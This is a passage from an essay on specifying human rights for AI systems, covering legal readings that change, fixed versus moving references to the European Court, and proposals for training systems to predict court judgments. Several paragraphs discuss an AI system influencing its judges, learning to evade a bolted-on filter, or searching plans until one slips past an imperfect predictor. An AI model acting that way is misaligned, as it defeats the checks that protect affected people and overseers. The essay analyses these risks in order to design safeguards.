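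AI could help with revision in a more limited way, by generating examples on which two candidate specifications disagree, as Dalrymple and colleagues suggest. For the return rule, it should find the disabled man, whom only the new rule protects, and a healthy asylum-seeker without specific evidence, whom only the old rule protects. A lawyer can check a dozen such cases against the judgment much more easily than she can check two pages of logic.

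They also propose deploying a system for a fixed period, after which it must pass verification again or switch to a safe mode. For a legal specification, the renewal could include a signed statement from a lawyer that the encoded reading is still current. If the renewal took place every three months and the lawyer noticed any change, the system would not follow an outdated reading for much longer than three months. The migration office has an obvious safe mode, which is to send every file for a full examination, but the photo agency has none because it has to choose between privacy and press freedom.

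### Certificates over several readings

People often know in advance that a reading may change. The Grand Chamber heard the Belarus cases in February 2025 and decided them 21 months later. During that time, an engineer could reasonably have expected the 2019 rule to survive or the Court to replace it for countries that instrumentalise migration.

The probability distribution over specifications that Dalrymple and colleagues suggest can represent this uncertainty. Let $w_i$ be the probability that reading $i$ is the right one, with the weights adding up to one. Let $b_i$ be the verifier's upper bound on the probability that the system violates reading $i$ in a given month. Then, by the ordinary rule for combining conditional probabilities,

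$$\Pr(\text{violation}) \le \sum_i w_i b_i$$

Suppose the migration office built its system for the 2019 rule, so that the bound under that reading is 0.001. The system does no screening for vulnerability, so under the possible new reading the bound is 0.3. The office's lawyers give the 2019 reading a weight of 0.8 and the new one 0.2:

$$0.8 \times 0.001 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.0608$$

Then the Court announces its judgment. The lawyers keep a weight of 0.05 for the chance that the new test doesn't cover returns to the country in question and give the rest to the new reading:

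$$0.05 \times 0.001 + 0.95 \times 0.3 \approx 0.285$$

The system and both of the verifier's bounds are unchanged, but the guarantee is almost five times weaker because the lawyers changed their minds about the law.

This calculation can be useful well before a judgment. If the office may tolerate a violation probability of at most 0.01, the system passes only while the new reading's weight is about 3 per cent or less. It would already have failed at a weight of 20 per cent, so the engineers could have started work on the screening before the Court ruled.

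The weighted figure of about 6 per cent can also mislead people, because it averages two very different cases. The probability of a violation is at most 0.1 per cent if one reading is right and may be as high as 30 per cent if the other is. Averaging also fits badly with an absolute right, since a good result under the likelier reading can hide a very bad one under the other. A more cautious office could require a pass under each serious reading separately, which the guaranteed-safe framework allows. The office's bound would then be 0.3 from the start.

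Neither method covers a reading that nobody has thought of yet. In 2019, the exception for instrumentalised migration was such a reading. The calculation should therefore reserve some weight for unknown readings and use a bound of 1 for them, since the verifier has proved nothing about them. But reserving even 2 per cent adds 0.02 to the total, and that alone is twice the office's limit. Either the limit has to be looser than engineers are used to, or the guarantee has to include the explicit assumption that the list of readings is complete.

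### Who sets the weights?

The developer is probably the worst choice to set the weights, though also the obvious one. A company that wants approval for its system can cut the new reading's weight from 20 per cent to 2 without changing any code, and it can usually find a lawyer who considers the lower figure defensible. A ministry that is a party to the pending case has much the same incentive.

Dalrymple and colleagues want collective deliberation to determine the criteria for acceptable risk. That makes sense for the limit of 0.01, because how much risk to impose on asylum-seekers is a question of values. But the weights, at least while a case is pending, are partly a forecast of what a court will do. People who follow the Court closely are likely to forecast better than a citizens' assembly, and one can check their forecasts against the later judgments. When two bodies of equal rank disagree,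 as the European Court and the Human Rights Committee do about the full-face veil, a future judgment may never settle the matter. The weight then reflects a political choice about which body should be followed, and calling it a probability makes that choice look technical.

It would help if the verifier published only the bound for each reading, and a regulator or an independent panel published the weights, with reasons and a date. Anyone could then calculate the weighted total. Dalrymple and colleagues say a strength of their approach is that outsiders can challenge the assumptions behind a guarantee. Outsiders can challenge the weights only if they can see them separately from the total.

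### How AI developers revise their own texts

Large AI companies already publish and revise looser specifications, written in ordinary language. In May 2024 OpenAI released the first draft of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, and it published several dated revisions in 2025. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in May 2023, was a list of short principles that drew partly on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced the list with a much longer text that explains the reasons for the behaviour the company wants.

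Dated versions let outsiders compare the wording, which is more than many public authorities offer for their internal guidance. But the implication test has no equivalent for prose, so nobody can prove that a model that followed one edition also follows the next. The closest substitute is to run the model on the same cases before and after the change. The results are harder to interpret for Anthropic's later text than for its earlier list, because a revised explanation may affect behaviour in cases it never mentions.

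In the February 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI acknowledged that the models it had in use did not yet fully reflect the document. The behaviour a version describes may therefore reach users after its publication date, or only in part. Someone who wanted to know which rules a model was meant to follow when it gave a particular answer in 2025 would need both the date of the text and a record of which text the company had used to train that model.

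## Pointing to a court instead of copying its reading

Updating a specification by hand requires someone to read each new judgment and edit the rules. A specification could instead refer to the court itself, so that "degrading" means whatever the European Court currently takes it to mean. Legislators have long drafted references like this, and lawyers understand the problems with them fairly well.

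A *fixed reference* adopts another body's reading as of one date, while a *moving reference* adopts that reading as it changes. Britain uses both. When it left the European Union, it kept thousands of EU rules in domestic law. Under the European Union (Withdrawal) Act 2018, judges generally interpret those rules in line with what the EU's Court of Justice had decided by the end of 2020. They may look at later decisions but don't have to follow them.

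Section 2 of the Human Rights Act 1998 requires a British court deciding a question about a Convention right to "take into account" any relevant judgment of the European Court of Human Rights, "whenever made or given". This is a moving reference, meaning that it covers future judgments without a new statute.

Let $V_t(a)$ mean that action $a$ violates the right on the Court's reading at time $t$. The two kinds of reference are then:

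$$\begin{aligned}\text{fixed:}\quad &\mathrm{Does}(a,t) \Rightarrow \neg V_{2019}(a)\\ \text{moving:}\quad &\mathrm{Does}(a,t) \Rightarrow \neg V_t(a)\end{aligned}$$

An engineer can try to write out $V_{2019}$ because the judgments exist, but nobody can write out $V_{2030}$. The moving rule never goes out of date, but a verifier can't use it until somebody supplies the current $V_t$.

### "No more, but certainly no less"

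"Take into account" is a loose instruction, and British judges took years to settle how closely to follow the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. In *Ullah* (2004), Lord Bingham held that national courts must keep pace with the Court's case-law as it evolves, "no more, but certainly no less". He allowed exceptions in special circumstances, but some judges came to feel they had no choice. In June 2009 the House of Lords considered whether the government could restrict the liberty of terrorism suspects on the basis of secret evidence. The Strasbourg court's Grand Chamber had recently held, in a case about detention, that suspects must know enough about the allegations to answer them. Lord Hoffmann thought the Grand Chamber was wrong but followed it anyway. Lord Rodger wrote that the Strasbourg ruling settled the case.

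Six months later, in *Horncastle*, the new Supreme Court refused to follow a Strasbourg judgment in which a Chamber had held that a trial is unfair if the conviction rests solely or decisively on a statement by a witness whom the defence could not question. The British judges explained that English law already had safeguards against unreliable statements, and that the Chamber had not properly considered them. In December 2011 the Grand Chamber reconsidered the Chamber's case, dropped the automatic rule and accepted that such a conviction can be fair if the safeguards are strong enough.

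A machine that applied each new judgment immediately would have adopted the Chamber's rule in 2009 and dropped it in 2011. A machine that waited for final judgments would never have adopted it, because the Chamber's judgment did not become final. Anyone who writes a moving reference to the Court has to choose between the two.

*Horncastle* loosened the "no less" half of Lord Bingham's formula. The Supreme Court dealt with "no more" in *AB* (2021), which concerned a 15-year-old boy whom a young offender institution had kept alone in his cell for most of the day. His lawyers argued that solitary confinement of a child always violates Article 3. The European Court had never adopted such a rule, and the Supreme Court declined to create one. But Lord Reed explained that British judges can still decide questions the European Court has not yet faced, and should use the principles in its case-law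 to try to anticipate its answer. Some AI researchers want to give a machine a similar forecasting task.

Under Article 52(3) of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, a Charter right that corresponds to a right in the European Convention on Human Rights has the same meaning and scope. The official explanations to the Charter refer to the European Court of Human Rights' case law as well as the Convention's text, so that meaning can change as the Court decides new cases. EU law may depart from the Court's reading only to give more protection.

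### Three designs

An engineer could borrow three designs from these examples. The table applies each to a healthy adult whom Belarus has steered to the Polish border and who asks for asylum there in December 2026 without specific evidence of risk.

| Design | Legal model | What the system requires before a return |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the reading at a date | Withdrawal Act 2018 | The assessment of Belarus's asylum procedure that the Court required in 2019 |
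| Always follow the Court | Lord Rodger's view in 2009 | Only the screening that the Court required in November 2026 |
| Follow unless there is a stated reason not to | *Horncastle* | The November 2026 screening, unless the responsible authority has published a reason to keep the 2019 assessment |

The *Horncastle* design looks attractive because it combines updates with a way to decline them, but somebody needs the authority to decline. The Supreme Court had that authority, gave its reasons in public, and received an answer from the Grand Chamber. A software company has no such standing, and it could easily find reasons to decline judgments that are expensive to implement. It would be safer to give the power to a regulator or a national court, and the AI system certainly should not have it.

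One could also copy the Charter and permit only departures that add protection. That works for the return rule but not where rights conflict, as in the photo agency's case.

### Does a moving reference give away the power to make law?

Critics of moving references object that a legislature that adopts another body's future decisions agrees to rules it has never seen. That body answers to different people, or to nobody, and may be considering different problems. German lawyers call such references "dynamic", and the Federal Constitutional Court accepts them only within limits, because parliament must remain responsible for the content of the law.

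The usual reply is that the legislature chose the reference and can repeal it. Parliament could amend section 2 of the Human Rights Act at any time, and it knew in 1998 that the Court changes its readings, since the living instrument doctrine was then 20 years old. This reply is good for a legislature that pays attention and can act quickly, but weaker where repeal is difficult, as with the Charter, which the EU's member states can change only by unanimous agreement.

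AI specifications add to this objection. Judges in Strasbourg write to settle a dispute between one applicant and one government, and they expect officials and national judges to apply their rulings sensibly. They have not agreed to write instructions for software that could apply an ambiguous sentence to ten thousand files overnight. But an engineer who copies a reading by hand also makes law in a sense whenever she picks a number for "real risk", and she has less legitimacy than a court. A moving reference at least leaves the main decisions to people whose job is to make them.

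### Compliance as a predicted judgment

The fullest proposal for tying AI systems to a court is *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (Bajgar and Horenovsky, 2022), published in final form in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2023. It covers only *negative* rights, which protect people from interference, such as the rights to life and property and the right not to be tortured. *Positive* rights entitle people to receive something, such as health care, and Bajgar and Horenovsky see no reason why every AI system should have to provide such things.

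Their central proposal is to define conduct as compliant with human rights if a particular adjudication system would judge that it is. They leave the meaning of "degrading" to be set by the adjudicators' answers. The idea goes back to the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who argued in 1897 that studying law means predicting what courts will do. Verfassungsblog's *Narrow Rules are not Enough* (2022), a short version by the same two authors, uses the European Court as its example. The Court in essence answers yes or no to whether the conduct brought before it complies with human rights.

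The adjudicators would rule on only a small fraction of cases. For the rest, the AI system would predict their judgment before acting and drop any plan that risks an adverse one. Bajgar and Horenovsky treat this prediction as a machine-learning task. The input is a description of the plan and its circumstances, and the output is an expected penalty that reflects the probability and severity of a violation. The system could learn from case-law, statutes, legal commentary, human feedback and general text. It could also use hand-written constraints where they are sufficient for compliance, such as a rule that a robot must keep a minimum distance from people.

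To stop the system from trading rights against its task, they suggest a penalty large enough to outweigh any possible gain. Let $R_{\max}$ be the most reward the system can earn from its task, and $p$ the highest probability of a violation that anyone is willing to tolerate. The penalty for a violation is then

$$-\frac{R_{\max}}{p}$$

If $R_{\max}$ is 100 and $p$ is one in ten thousand, the penalty is a million points. A plan with exactly that risk has an expected penalty of 100, which cancels the maximum reward, so no riskier plan is worth choosing. But a plan that earns the full 100 points at half the risk has an expected penalty of 50, leaving a net gain of 50. Bajgar and Horenovsky accept this even for absolute rights, because almost every action carries some risk and a system that tolerated none could do almost nothing. They may well be right, but their approach requires someone to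 choose $p$.

They add three requirements. First, no other goal may override the protection of rights. Second, the system must not try to get around that protection, so its designers should train it on the task and the penalty together instead of adding a separate filter that it could learn to evade. Third, when the system is unsure, it should prefer something people have already approved, or ask. If adjudicators disagree, it can avoid whatever any of them would condemn.

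Bajgar and Horenovsky would leave new readings of human rights to institutions. They want states to agree on a convention that lists the protected rights and can be amended. Specialised courts or an international agency would interpret it, with some room for regional differences, and national law would enforce it against companies. They insist that legislators and adjudicators must be able to overrule obsolete sources, so that AI systems don't preserve the values of one period. If a judgment from 1990 were overruled, it would remain in the training data but no longer count as a correct answer.

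### Which judges should the system predict?

Bajgar and Horenovsky name manipulation as one of the main open problems in their proposal, since a system could get a favourable judgment by influencing the judges instead of behaving well. They suggest deciding at random whether the system carries out a plan. If it does, people check its prediction of the consequences. If it doesn't, a later and better-equipped panel judges the plan, which cannot have influenced the panel's verdict because nobody acted on it. They also want adjudicators to be able to revise their judgments once long-term effects or past deception come to light.

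Revisable judgments make deception riskier, but they also change what the system has to predict. A system in 2009 that predicted that the judges of 2011 would review its conduct would have been less likely to send Mr Bayatyan's file to the prosecutor, which seems like an improvement. But a system at the Lithuanian border in April 2022 that had predicted the judgments of November 2026 would have skipped the assessment of Belarus's asylum procedure while the Court's published reading still required it. Few people would want border guards to reason that way. A designer could avoid this by having the system follow the stricter of the current reading and the predicted one.

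Defining compliance as whatever the adjudicators would say oddly implies that they can't be mistaken, and that a dissenting judge has only made a poor forecast. H. L. A. Hart objected to prediction theories of law on similar grounds. A judge deciding a case looks for reasons rather than predicting her own decision. This objection doesn't defeat the proposal, because an AI system is closer to a company asking its lawyer what a court would do. But the system could not replace the court, since a forecast of the judges' decision gives them no reason to decide one way or the other.

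The European Court hears complaints only against states, so it has never ruled on the duties of a photo agency's software toward a princess or of a robot toward a pedestrian. A predictor trained on its judgments would have to guess how judges would extend those judgments to defendants that never appear before them. The new courts in the proposal would eventually provide such rulings, but nobody had set one up by late 2026.

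### The target updates, but the system doesn't

In January 2026, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, a group of lawyers and computer scientists, extended the idea beyond human rights in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*. They propose designing AI systems to comply with the law that would apply if the systems were human. They see the law as a minimum standard of behaviour, which other safety methods would supplement. One of their arguments is that the standard is updated "automatically" as legislatures amend laws and courts reinterpret them, through processes that already exist and that the public can influence.

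Kolt and colleagues are right to put "automatically" in quotation marks, because a new judgment changes the law without changing the AI system. They acknowledge that making systems incorporate frequent and possibly large legal changes is a technical challenge, and that developers will have to keep updating both the legal material they use and the tests they run. They also warn that law often reacts too late to new technology. For the related problem of working out which country's law applies, they suggest databases that engineers update regularly and that the system consults while it works. The same method would suit new readings of a right, and it is probably faster than retraining a network after each judgment.

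A moving reference only shifts the work of updating. Someone still has to notice the judgment, decide what it changed and enter that change in the database. If nobody does, a system documented as following the Court's evolving reading will follow a fixed one, and its users may not know the date of that reading.

### How well can anyone predict the European Court?

According to *The Judge Variable* (2025), Aletras and colleagues reported 79 per cent accuracy in predicting Strasbourg judgments in 2016, using 584 cases, half of them violations. Critics who applied similar methods to more cases got consistently lower results. In 2019 Chalkidis and colleagues used neural networks on about 11,000 cases and reached up to 82 per cent.

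Such figures depend heavily on how researchers choose the test cases. If they shuffle all the judgments and hold some back at random, the model can learn from a 2015 judgment before predicting one from 2010. A deployed system has no later judgments to learn from. In 2020 three of the four researchers behind a prediction website for the Court measured the difference. With shuffled cases, their program predicted violations of nine articles with an average accuracy of 75 per cent. When they trained it on older cases and tested it on later ones, the average fell to between 58 and 68 per cent. A version given only the judges' surnames reached 65 per cent, which suggests that part of the program's accuracy had little to do with what the Convention requires.

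The Court also writes the summary of facts that most of these programs read, and publishes it with the decision. The website that Medvedeva, Xu and colleagues describe in *JURI SAYS* avoids this by using the short statements the Court releases when it notifies a government of a case, often years before judgment. Splitting cases by date has also become common. The standard dataset described in *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) uses judgments from 2001 to 2016 for training and from 2017 to 2019 for the final test.

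These early programs are far behind current language models, so their scores are weak evidence of what is possible now. There is little newer evidence, and it is not encouraging. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on 22 recent cases about freedom of expression. The model received the facts of each case and a list of the precedents that the Court went on to cite, which no real forecaster would have. It got 82 per cent right with minimal instructions and 77 per cent with an expert's step-by-step guidance. Always answering "violation" would also have scored 77 per cent. The two scores differ by a single case, so the test is too small to show much skill or rule it out. Some of the judgments also came out before the model's training data ended, so it may have seen them.

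In a stricter and much larger test, *How Much is a Human Right Worth?*, Pu, Gonzalez-Salzberg and colleagues (2026) had programs predict how much the Court would award for suffering and humiliation once it had found a violation. They collected 14,575 judgments, trained on those up to July 2019 and tested on those from December 2021 to March 2026. The best program was off by about €9,900 on average, only 10.2 per cent better than the €11,000 error from guessing the same typical award every time. Prompted language models, including GPT-5.4, did worse than a conventional statistical method using a table of case features.

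On a harder subset, which includes every Grand Chamber judgment in the test period, the average error was about twice as large. The error of the constant guess also doubled, so this may only show that awards in these cases vary more, not that leading cases are especially unpredictable. Predicting a sum that the judges set without a formula is also harder in some ways than predicting yes or no. The study gives reason for caution about precise predictions, but it doesn't settle whether a good model could predict violations.

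### Tests of human rights knowledge

*Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (Thais, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models understand human rights law, rather than whether they can predict a court's decisions. Its scenarios concern the right to water, and one describes an informal settlement where the public taps are often dry. Models had to say what kind of failure had occurred, pick the applicable rule, rank several rules by relevance and authority, and propose remedies. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 scored between 51 and 58 per cent overall. They scored 72 to 77 per cent on picking the rule but only 18 to 24 per cent on ranking rules.

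Thais and colleagues call this a pilot, and its scoring is unreliable in places. Two raters barely agreed beyond chance on which proposed remedies were adequate, and the ranking task demanded a close match with the official order. Even so, a model that often can't tell which obligation a state has breached is unlikely to be a reliable substitute for a committee that decides such questions. Newer models may do better, but the answer key will still need updating because it relies partly on general comments, which the committees replace from time to time.

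Ordinary safety tests are no substitute for testing compliance with codified rights. *UDHRBench* (2026) found that common measures of safety and fairness do not track such compliance, and that conventional filters missed the most serious failures.

Researchers at Google tried a different use of human rights, as a source of feedback during training. *Can AI Agents Be Aligned with Human Rights?* (Vazquez Llorente, Javed and Prabhakaran, 2026) describes 100 simulated failures by AI agents, which two small language models assessed under two sets of principles. One set came from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the other from government policies and corporate guidelines on AI risk. In one scenario, an agent overlooks a Japanese manual and wrongly reports that a surgical suture can be patented. The feedback based on the corporate and government principles recommended disclaimers and a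 patent attorney. With the human rights principles, the feedback also covered the risk that a patent could keep an affordable medical device from people who need it.

The experiment shows that a human rights vocabulary can direct a model's attention to people outside the conversation. Nobody compared the feedback with what a court would have held, and the Universal Declaration has no court of its own. This is therefore a fixed reference to a text from 1948, which the models interpret themselves. Vazquez Llorente and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept. They suggest that when rights clash, an agent should consult case law rather than weigh the rights itself. The hardest cases would then again depend on a moving reference, because case law changes as courts make new decisions.

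### Old cases and a new reading

Suppose a predictor had learned from every Strasbourg decision up to 2010 and then received Mr Bayatyan's file. No decision had held that Article 9 protects a refusal to do military service, and several had held the opposite. The predictor would very likely have answered "no violation" with high confidence. The instruction to be cautious when uncertain would not have helped, because nothing in the old decisions made the case look uncertain.

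Most wrong predictions come from unclear facts or a close balance between interests, and more data helps with those. But when a court changes its reading of a right, more data from before the change makes the predictor more confident in the wrong answer. Average accuracy can hide this failure. A predictor that gets only five cases in a thousand wrong is 99.5 per cent accurate, even if those five are the only cases that depend on a new reading.

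There are also few cases from which a model might learn how the Court changes its mind. *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law* (2025) uses 5,902 Chamber judgments on the right to a fair trial and only 191 from the Grand Chamber, about 3 per cent of the total. It treats the Chamber outcomes as indeterminate, which makes sense because the Grand Chamber may reach a different outcome if a case is referred to it, as it did in Mr Bayatyan's case.

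A better predictor would look beyond past outcomes. By 2010 almost every member state had recognised conscientious objection, the UN Human Rights Committee had started to protect objectors under the Covenant, and the Grand Chamber had agreed to rehear the case. A lawyer who knew this would have given Mr Bayatyan a decent chance. The narrow votes in the British gender recognition cases were a similar sign that the reading might change. Such changes are therefore partly predictable, but the useful evidence is in legislation, separate opinions and procedural news, which a model trained only on facts and outcomes isn't given.

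Once a new reading exists, the predictor still has to learn it. Ovcharov (2026), in *Temporal Concept Drift in Legal Judgment Prediction*, studied Ukrainian civil and commercial decisions from three periods: before the war, 2014 to 2021, and the full-scale invasion. Models trained on the pre-war decisions scored 11 to 27 points lower on decisions from 2022 to 2026. One model's score fell from 67 to 47. The same kind of model trained on the wartime decisions reached only 60, so about 7 of the 20 points lost reflect harder cases and 13 reflect old training data.

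Retraining in date order recovered 16 to 19 points on the newest decisions for the general-purpose models, without loss on the oldest. But Ovcharov had more than 100,000 training decisions from each period, and much of what changed was martial law and new statutes. After 24 November 2026 there were only three judgments on instrumentalised migration. Giving a language model those three judgments before it answers is more promising than waiting for thousands of examples to retrain it on. None of these tests measured whether a model given a single new judgment applies it correctly to the next file, the ability a moving reference needs most.

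### A proof about the predictor

Assume that somebody builds a good predictor anyway. Let $f(a)$ be its estimate of the probability that the Court would find a violation in action $a$, and $\tau$ the highest estimate at which the system may act. A trained network is a definite mathematical function, so a verifier could in principle prove the first of these lines:

$$\begin{aligned}\text{proved:}\quad &\mathrm{Does}(a,t) \Rightarrow f(a) < \tau\\ \text{assumed:}\quad &f(a) < \tau \Rightarrow \neg V_t(a)\\ \text{wanted:}\quad &\mathrm{Does}(a,t) \Rightarrow \neg V_t(a)\end{aligned}$$

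The assumption in the middle is about what judges will do, and no proof about the network establishes it. The evidence for it is test scores on past cases. Bajgar and Horenovsky hope for formal guarantees that bound the predictor's errors, and statisticians can provide such bounds. But the usual bounds require future cases to resemble past ones, which stops being true when the Court changes its reading. The certificate for $f$ would still be valid after such a judgment, because $f$ would not have changed.

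A system that searches for plans makes the gap wider. Suppose it considers 1,000 plans for some task, all of which would violate a right, and the predictor wrongly clears one violation in a thousand. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one plan gets through is

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63$$

The system then carries out a plan that passed. Even if the predictor caught 99.9 per cent of violations, this system would commit one about 63 per cent of the time. This is why Bajgar and Horenovsky don't want the system to work against its own safeguard.

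A predictor is easier to defend as a supplement to a written rule. The migration office could require both that the 2019 return rule allow a return and that the predictor estimate a low risk of a violation. Adding a condition can only remove returns, so the certificate for the written rule remains valid. If the predictor raises a false alarm, an official examines a claim that the office could lawfully have skipped. The predictor might also flag the disabled man whom the 2019 rule misses. But if the Court narrows a right, the combination can't follow the change, because the written rule still applies in full. The combination also doesn't help the photo agency, which has no safe default.

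## What is lost and gained by fixing one reading

If a rule fixes one reading of a right, it has to be updated when a new judgment changes that reading. Critics of automated law make a more serious charge, that a fixed rule can prevent such a judgment from ever being made.

One argument against fixing a reading starts from the claim that some of today's readings are wrong. Courts correct a wrong reading when people break or contest a rule and the dispute reaches a judge. A system that enforces the rule in advance prevents many of those disputes, so the wrong reading lasts longer than it would if less efficient officials enforced it.

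Custers (2023), in *The right to break the law?*, makes this argument about law in general. He distinguishes surveillance, which detects violations so that someone can punish them, from *technoregulation*, which makes them impossible by design, as when software keeps a drone away from an airport. If a speed camera catches a man driving his wife, who is in labour, to hospital, he can explain himself to a judge. If software had kept his car to the limit instead, he would have no fine to appeal against, so no judge would hear why his case should be an exception.

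### Do wrong readings need rule-breakers?

Some present readings will almost certainly need revising. The European Court has since abandoned the readings on gender recognition and conscientious objection that stood in 1990. But calling the old readings wrong assumes that later ones are better, and anyone who preferred the 2019 return rule to the November 2026 exception will disagree. Custers compares legal change to evolution, in which selection acts on variation, and concedes that most deviations, like most mutations, are not improvements. The argument needs only the weaker claim that some readings will need changing and nobody knows which.

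Custers gives disobedience a central role. Under apartheid in South Africa and segregation in the United States, the procedures for changing the rules were as unfair as the rules, so people had to resist before anyone would negotiate with them. European human rights cases depend less on disobedience. Mr Bayatyan and Sonia Yaker broke the law, but Christine Goodwin only asked for recognition that officials refused. The applicant in *S.A.S. v. France* complained to the Court on the day the veil ban took effect, before anyone had fined her. These people needed a law or decision that affected them personally, and a way to reach a court.

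Correction can also come from outside the courts. Custers points out that many Western countries stopped prosecuting blasphemy in the 1970s and 1980s and later repealed the offence. Software that provably enforced every offence could not have stopped enforcing this one before its repeal.

### Two systems from 1990

Suppose a government bought two certified systems in 1990, one for its birth register and one for its borders, and never updated them. The registry system follows the Court's reading in *Cossey* and never alters the recorded sex. The border system follows *Soering*, decided a year earlier, and sends nobody to a country where they face a real risk of torture or inhuman treatment. The Court had not yet dealt with removal to a country that might send the person on to a more dangerous one.

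| Later applicant | What the 1990 system does | Can the case still reach a court? |
|---|---|---|
| Christine Goodwin | Refuses to alter the register | Yes, because she can challenge the refusal |
| Mr Ilias and Mr Ahmed | Returns both men if it finds no danger in Serbia itself | Only if they get a decision, or find a lawyer after their return |
| A refugee whom the system stops from boarding a plane | Keeps the person from reaching the border | Probably not |

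The registry system changes very little, because British officials in the 1990s already refused to alter the register, and their refusals led to the cases of Sheffield, Horsham and Goodwin. The route to court would close only if the software gave people no way to submit the request, since they would then have no refusal to challenge. Hildebrandt (2020) raises this problem in *Code-Driven Law*, worrying that people will have to describe their situation in terms the software accepts and will be able to appeal only on those terms.

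The border system does more damage. Mr Ilias and Mr Ahmed spent 23 days in a transit zone, where they received written decisions and appealed before Hungary removed them. If a gate had opened towards Serbia within minutes of a scan, they would have had no decision to appeal. They could still have complained to the Strasbourg court from Serbia, but they would have needed a lawyer and proof of what had happened, and they would have had to meet the court's strict time limit.

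Refugees who never board the plane are in the worst position. In *M.N. and Others v. Belgium* (2020), a Syrian family had applied for visas at the Belgian embassy in Beirut to claim asylum in Belgium. The Grand Chamber held that they were not within Belgium's jurisdiction and declared their complaint inadmissible. An automated check at a foreign airport could have the same result for thousands of people.

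Losing some cases may not sound serious, since one judgment can change the law for everybody. If $n$ people are affected and each independently has a probability $q$ of getting a case to the Court, the chance that it hears at least one is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

If each of 5,000 people has a one in a thousand chance of bringing a case, the chance of at least one case is about 99 per cent. If the system cuts each person's chance to one in ten thousand, that figure falls to 39 per cent. But Britain lost only in the fourth case, *Goodwin*, and the same cut reduces the chance of at least four cases from nearly three in four to less than one in 500. If the Court needs to hear a complaint repeatedly before it changes its mind, a moderate obstacle can preserve a reading for a very long time.

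A border system would close the same routes to court even if engineers had updated its reading of human rights last week. Keeping that reading fixed makes the loss worse because the engineers also stop looking for errors.

### Which cases disappear?

Custers writes mostly about rules that bind citizens, but a specification based on a human right binds whoever runs the system. This changes which cases no longer arise. A certified system can still harm people in ways its reading of the right permits, and those people can complain that the reading is too weak. But because the system never does what the reading forbids, no case arises in which a government defends such conduct and asks the Court to narrow the right.

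When Lithuania's border guards returned the four Cubans, the government broke the 2019 rule, and the resulting case gave the Court an occasion to change it. If a certified system had enforced that rule at the border, officials would have assessed Belarus or examined the Cubans' claims, and the Court would have had no such case to decide.

Perfect compliance therefore tends to remove the cases that might narrow a right and leave those that might widen it. Many supporters of human rights would call that an advantage, but if the existing reading demands too much, courts have fewer chances to correct it, though a government can still argue its position in other states' cases. When two rights conflict, such as privacy and press freedom, both kinds of case can still arise, because either the publisher or the person it covered can complain after losing.

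Custers's original argument applies again when a state uses software to enforce its own laws against people. If metro gates in Paris stayed shut for anyone with a covered face, the police would have nobody to fine, so a case like Yaker's, which began with a conviction, would not arise in that form. A woman at the gate could still complain about the law itself, as the applicant in *S.A.S.* did, but she would have to work out whether to sue the transport company, the software supplier or the state.

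Günther (2026), in *Perfect Lawmaking and Perfect Legal Compliance*, fears that people who no longer have to judge what a norm requires may slowly lose the ability to criticise it. He is especially worried about personalised rules, such as a speed limit calculated for one driver on one rainy afternoon, because citizens who each receive a different command can't put themselves in one another's place. He offers no measurements to support this prediction, and he accepts some technical control, such as a device that stops a drunk driver from starting a car. A published specification that is the same for everyone would avoid secret, individual commands, but it would not give people practice in judging for themselves.

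### When state practice comes from software

A fixed reading could also affect the Court through the evidence it consults. European consensus depends partly on what states do in practice. Suppose 30 of the 46 member states buy border software from one supplier, certified on the same reading of Article 3. Ten years later, a survey finds those 30 states doing the same thing. Much of this apparent agreement may come from a choice by one team of engineers. The practice the software produced would then be evidence against an applicant who wants the Court to abandon that reading.

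Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, study a similar kind of double counting between people and a language model. In their mathematical model, $N-1$ people and one AI adviser try to estimate an unknown quantity. In each round, everyone takes a fresh, noisy measurement. The adviser combines their current beliefs and sends back the result. People treat it as independent evidence, although it partly consists of their own earlier opinions. Let $\lambda_1$ be the weight the adviser gives to each person's belief, and $\lambda_2$ the weight each person gives to the adviser's. The group fails to converge on the truth, with probability one, if

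$$(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$$

With 100 people, two weights just above 0.1 are enough to make early errors soon outweigh all the later evidence. New measurements add a fixed amount of confidence each round, but every trip around the loop multiplies the existing confidence by more than one.

If the Court took the adviser's place and 46 states took the people's, weights of about 0.15 would be enough. But the comparison is limited, because a right is not a quantity that states measure, and the Court knows that governments adjust their laws to its judgments, whereas the people in the model don't know where the adviser's opinion comes from. Judges can count 30 states that use one supplier as one, or give more weight to what parliaments have voted for, but only if someone records where each state's practice came from. States have also always copied one another, so the problem is older than software,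 and in *Goodwin* the Court gave little weight to the lack of a common approach.

The experiments by Qiu and colleagues provide mixed support for their hypothesis. In a simulation, GPT-4.1 Nano played 100 people and an authority that they consulted on four topics from a Reddit debating forum. Opinions converged near one end of the scale on every topic, but the researchers had told the simulated people how much to trust the authority. They also analysed about 838,000 real conversations with ChatGPT models and found that the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages turned downwards at all three version changes they could test. But over the whole year, it fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 Turbo users. When they followed individual heavy users, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, though only two were statistically significant.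 They call the evidence preliminary and note that fact-checking, or AI abilities that don't come from human opinions, could counteract the loop.

Qiu and colleagues' model is a better argument against an AI system that keeps learning than against a fixed specification. The loop exists because the adviser keeps absorbing the beliefs of the people it advises. If engineers never retrain a system on its users' opinions, $\lambda_1$ is zero, so the product is zero and the model predicts no lock-in of this kind. A predictor that retrains on judgments it has influenced would be much closer to the case they describe. A fixed rule may still be wrong, and it may still contaminate the survey of state practice.

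### Code in place of text

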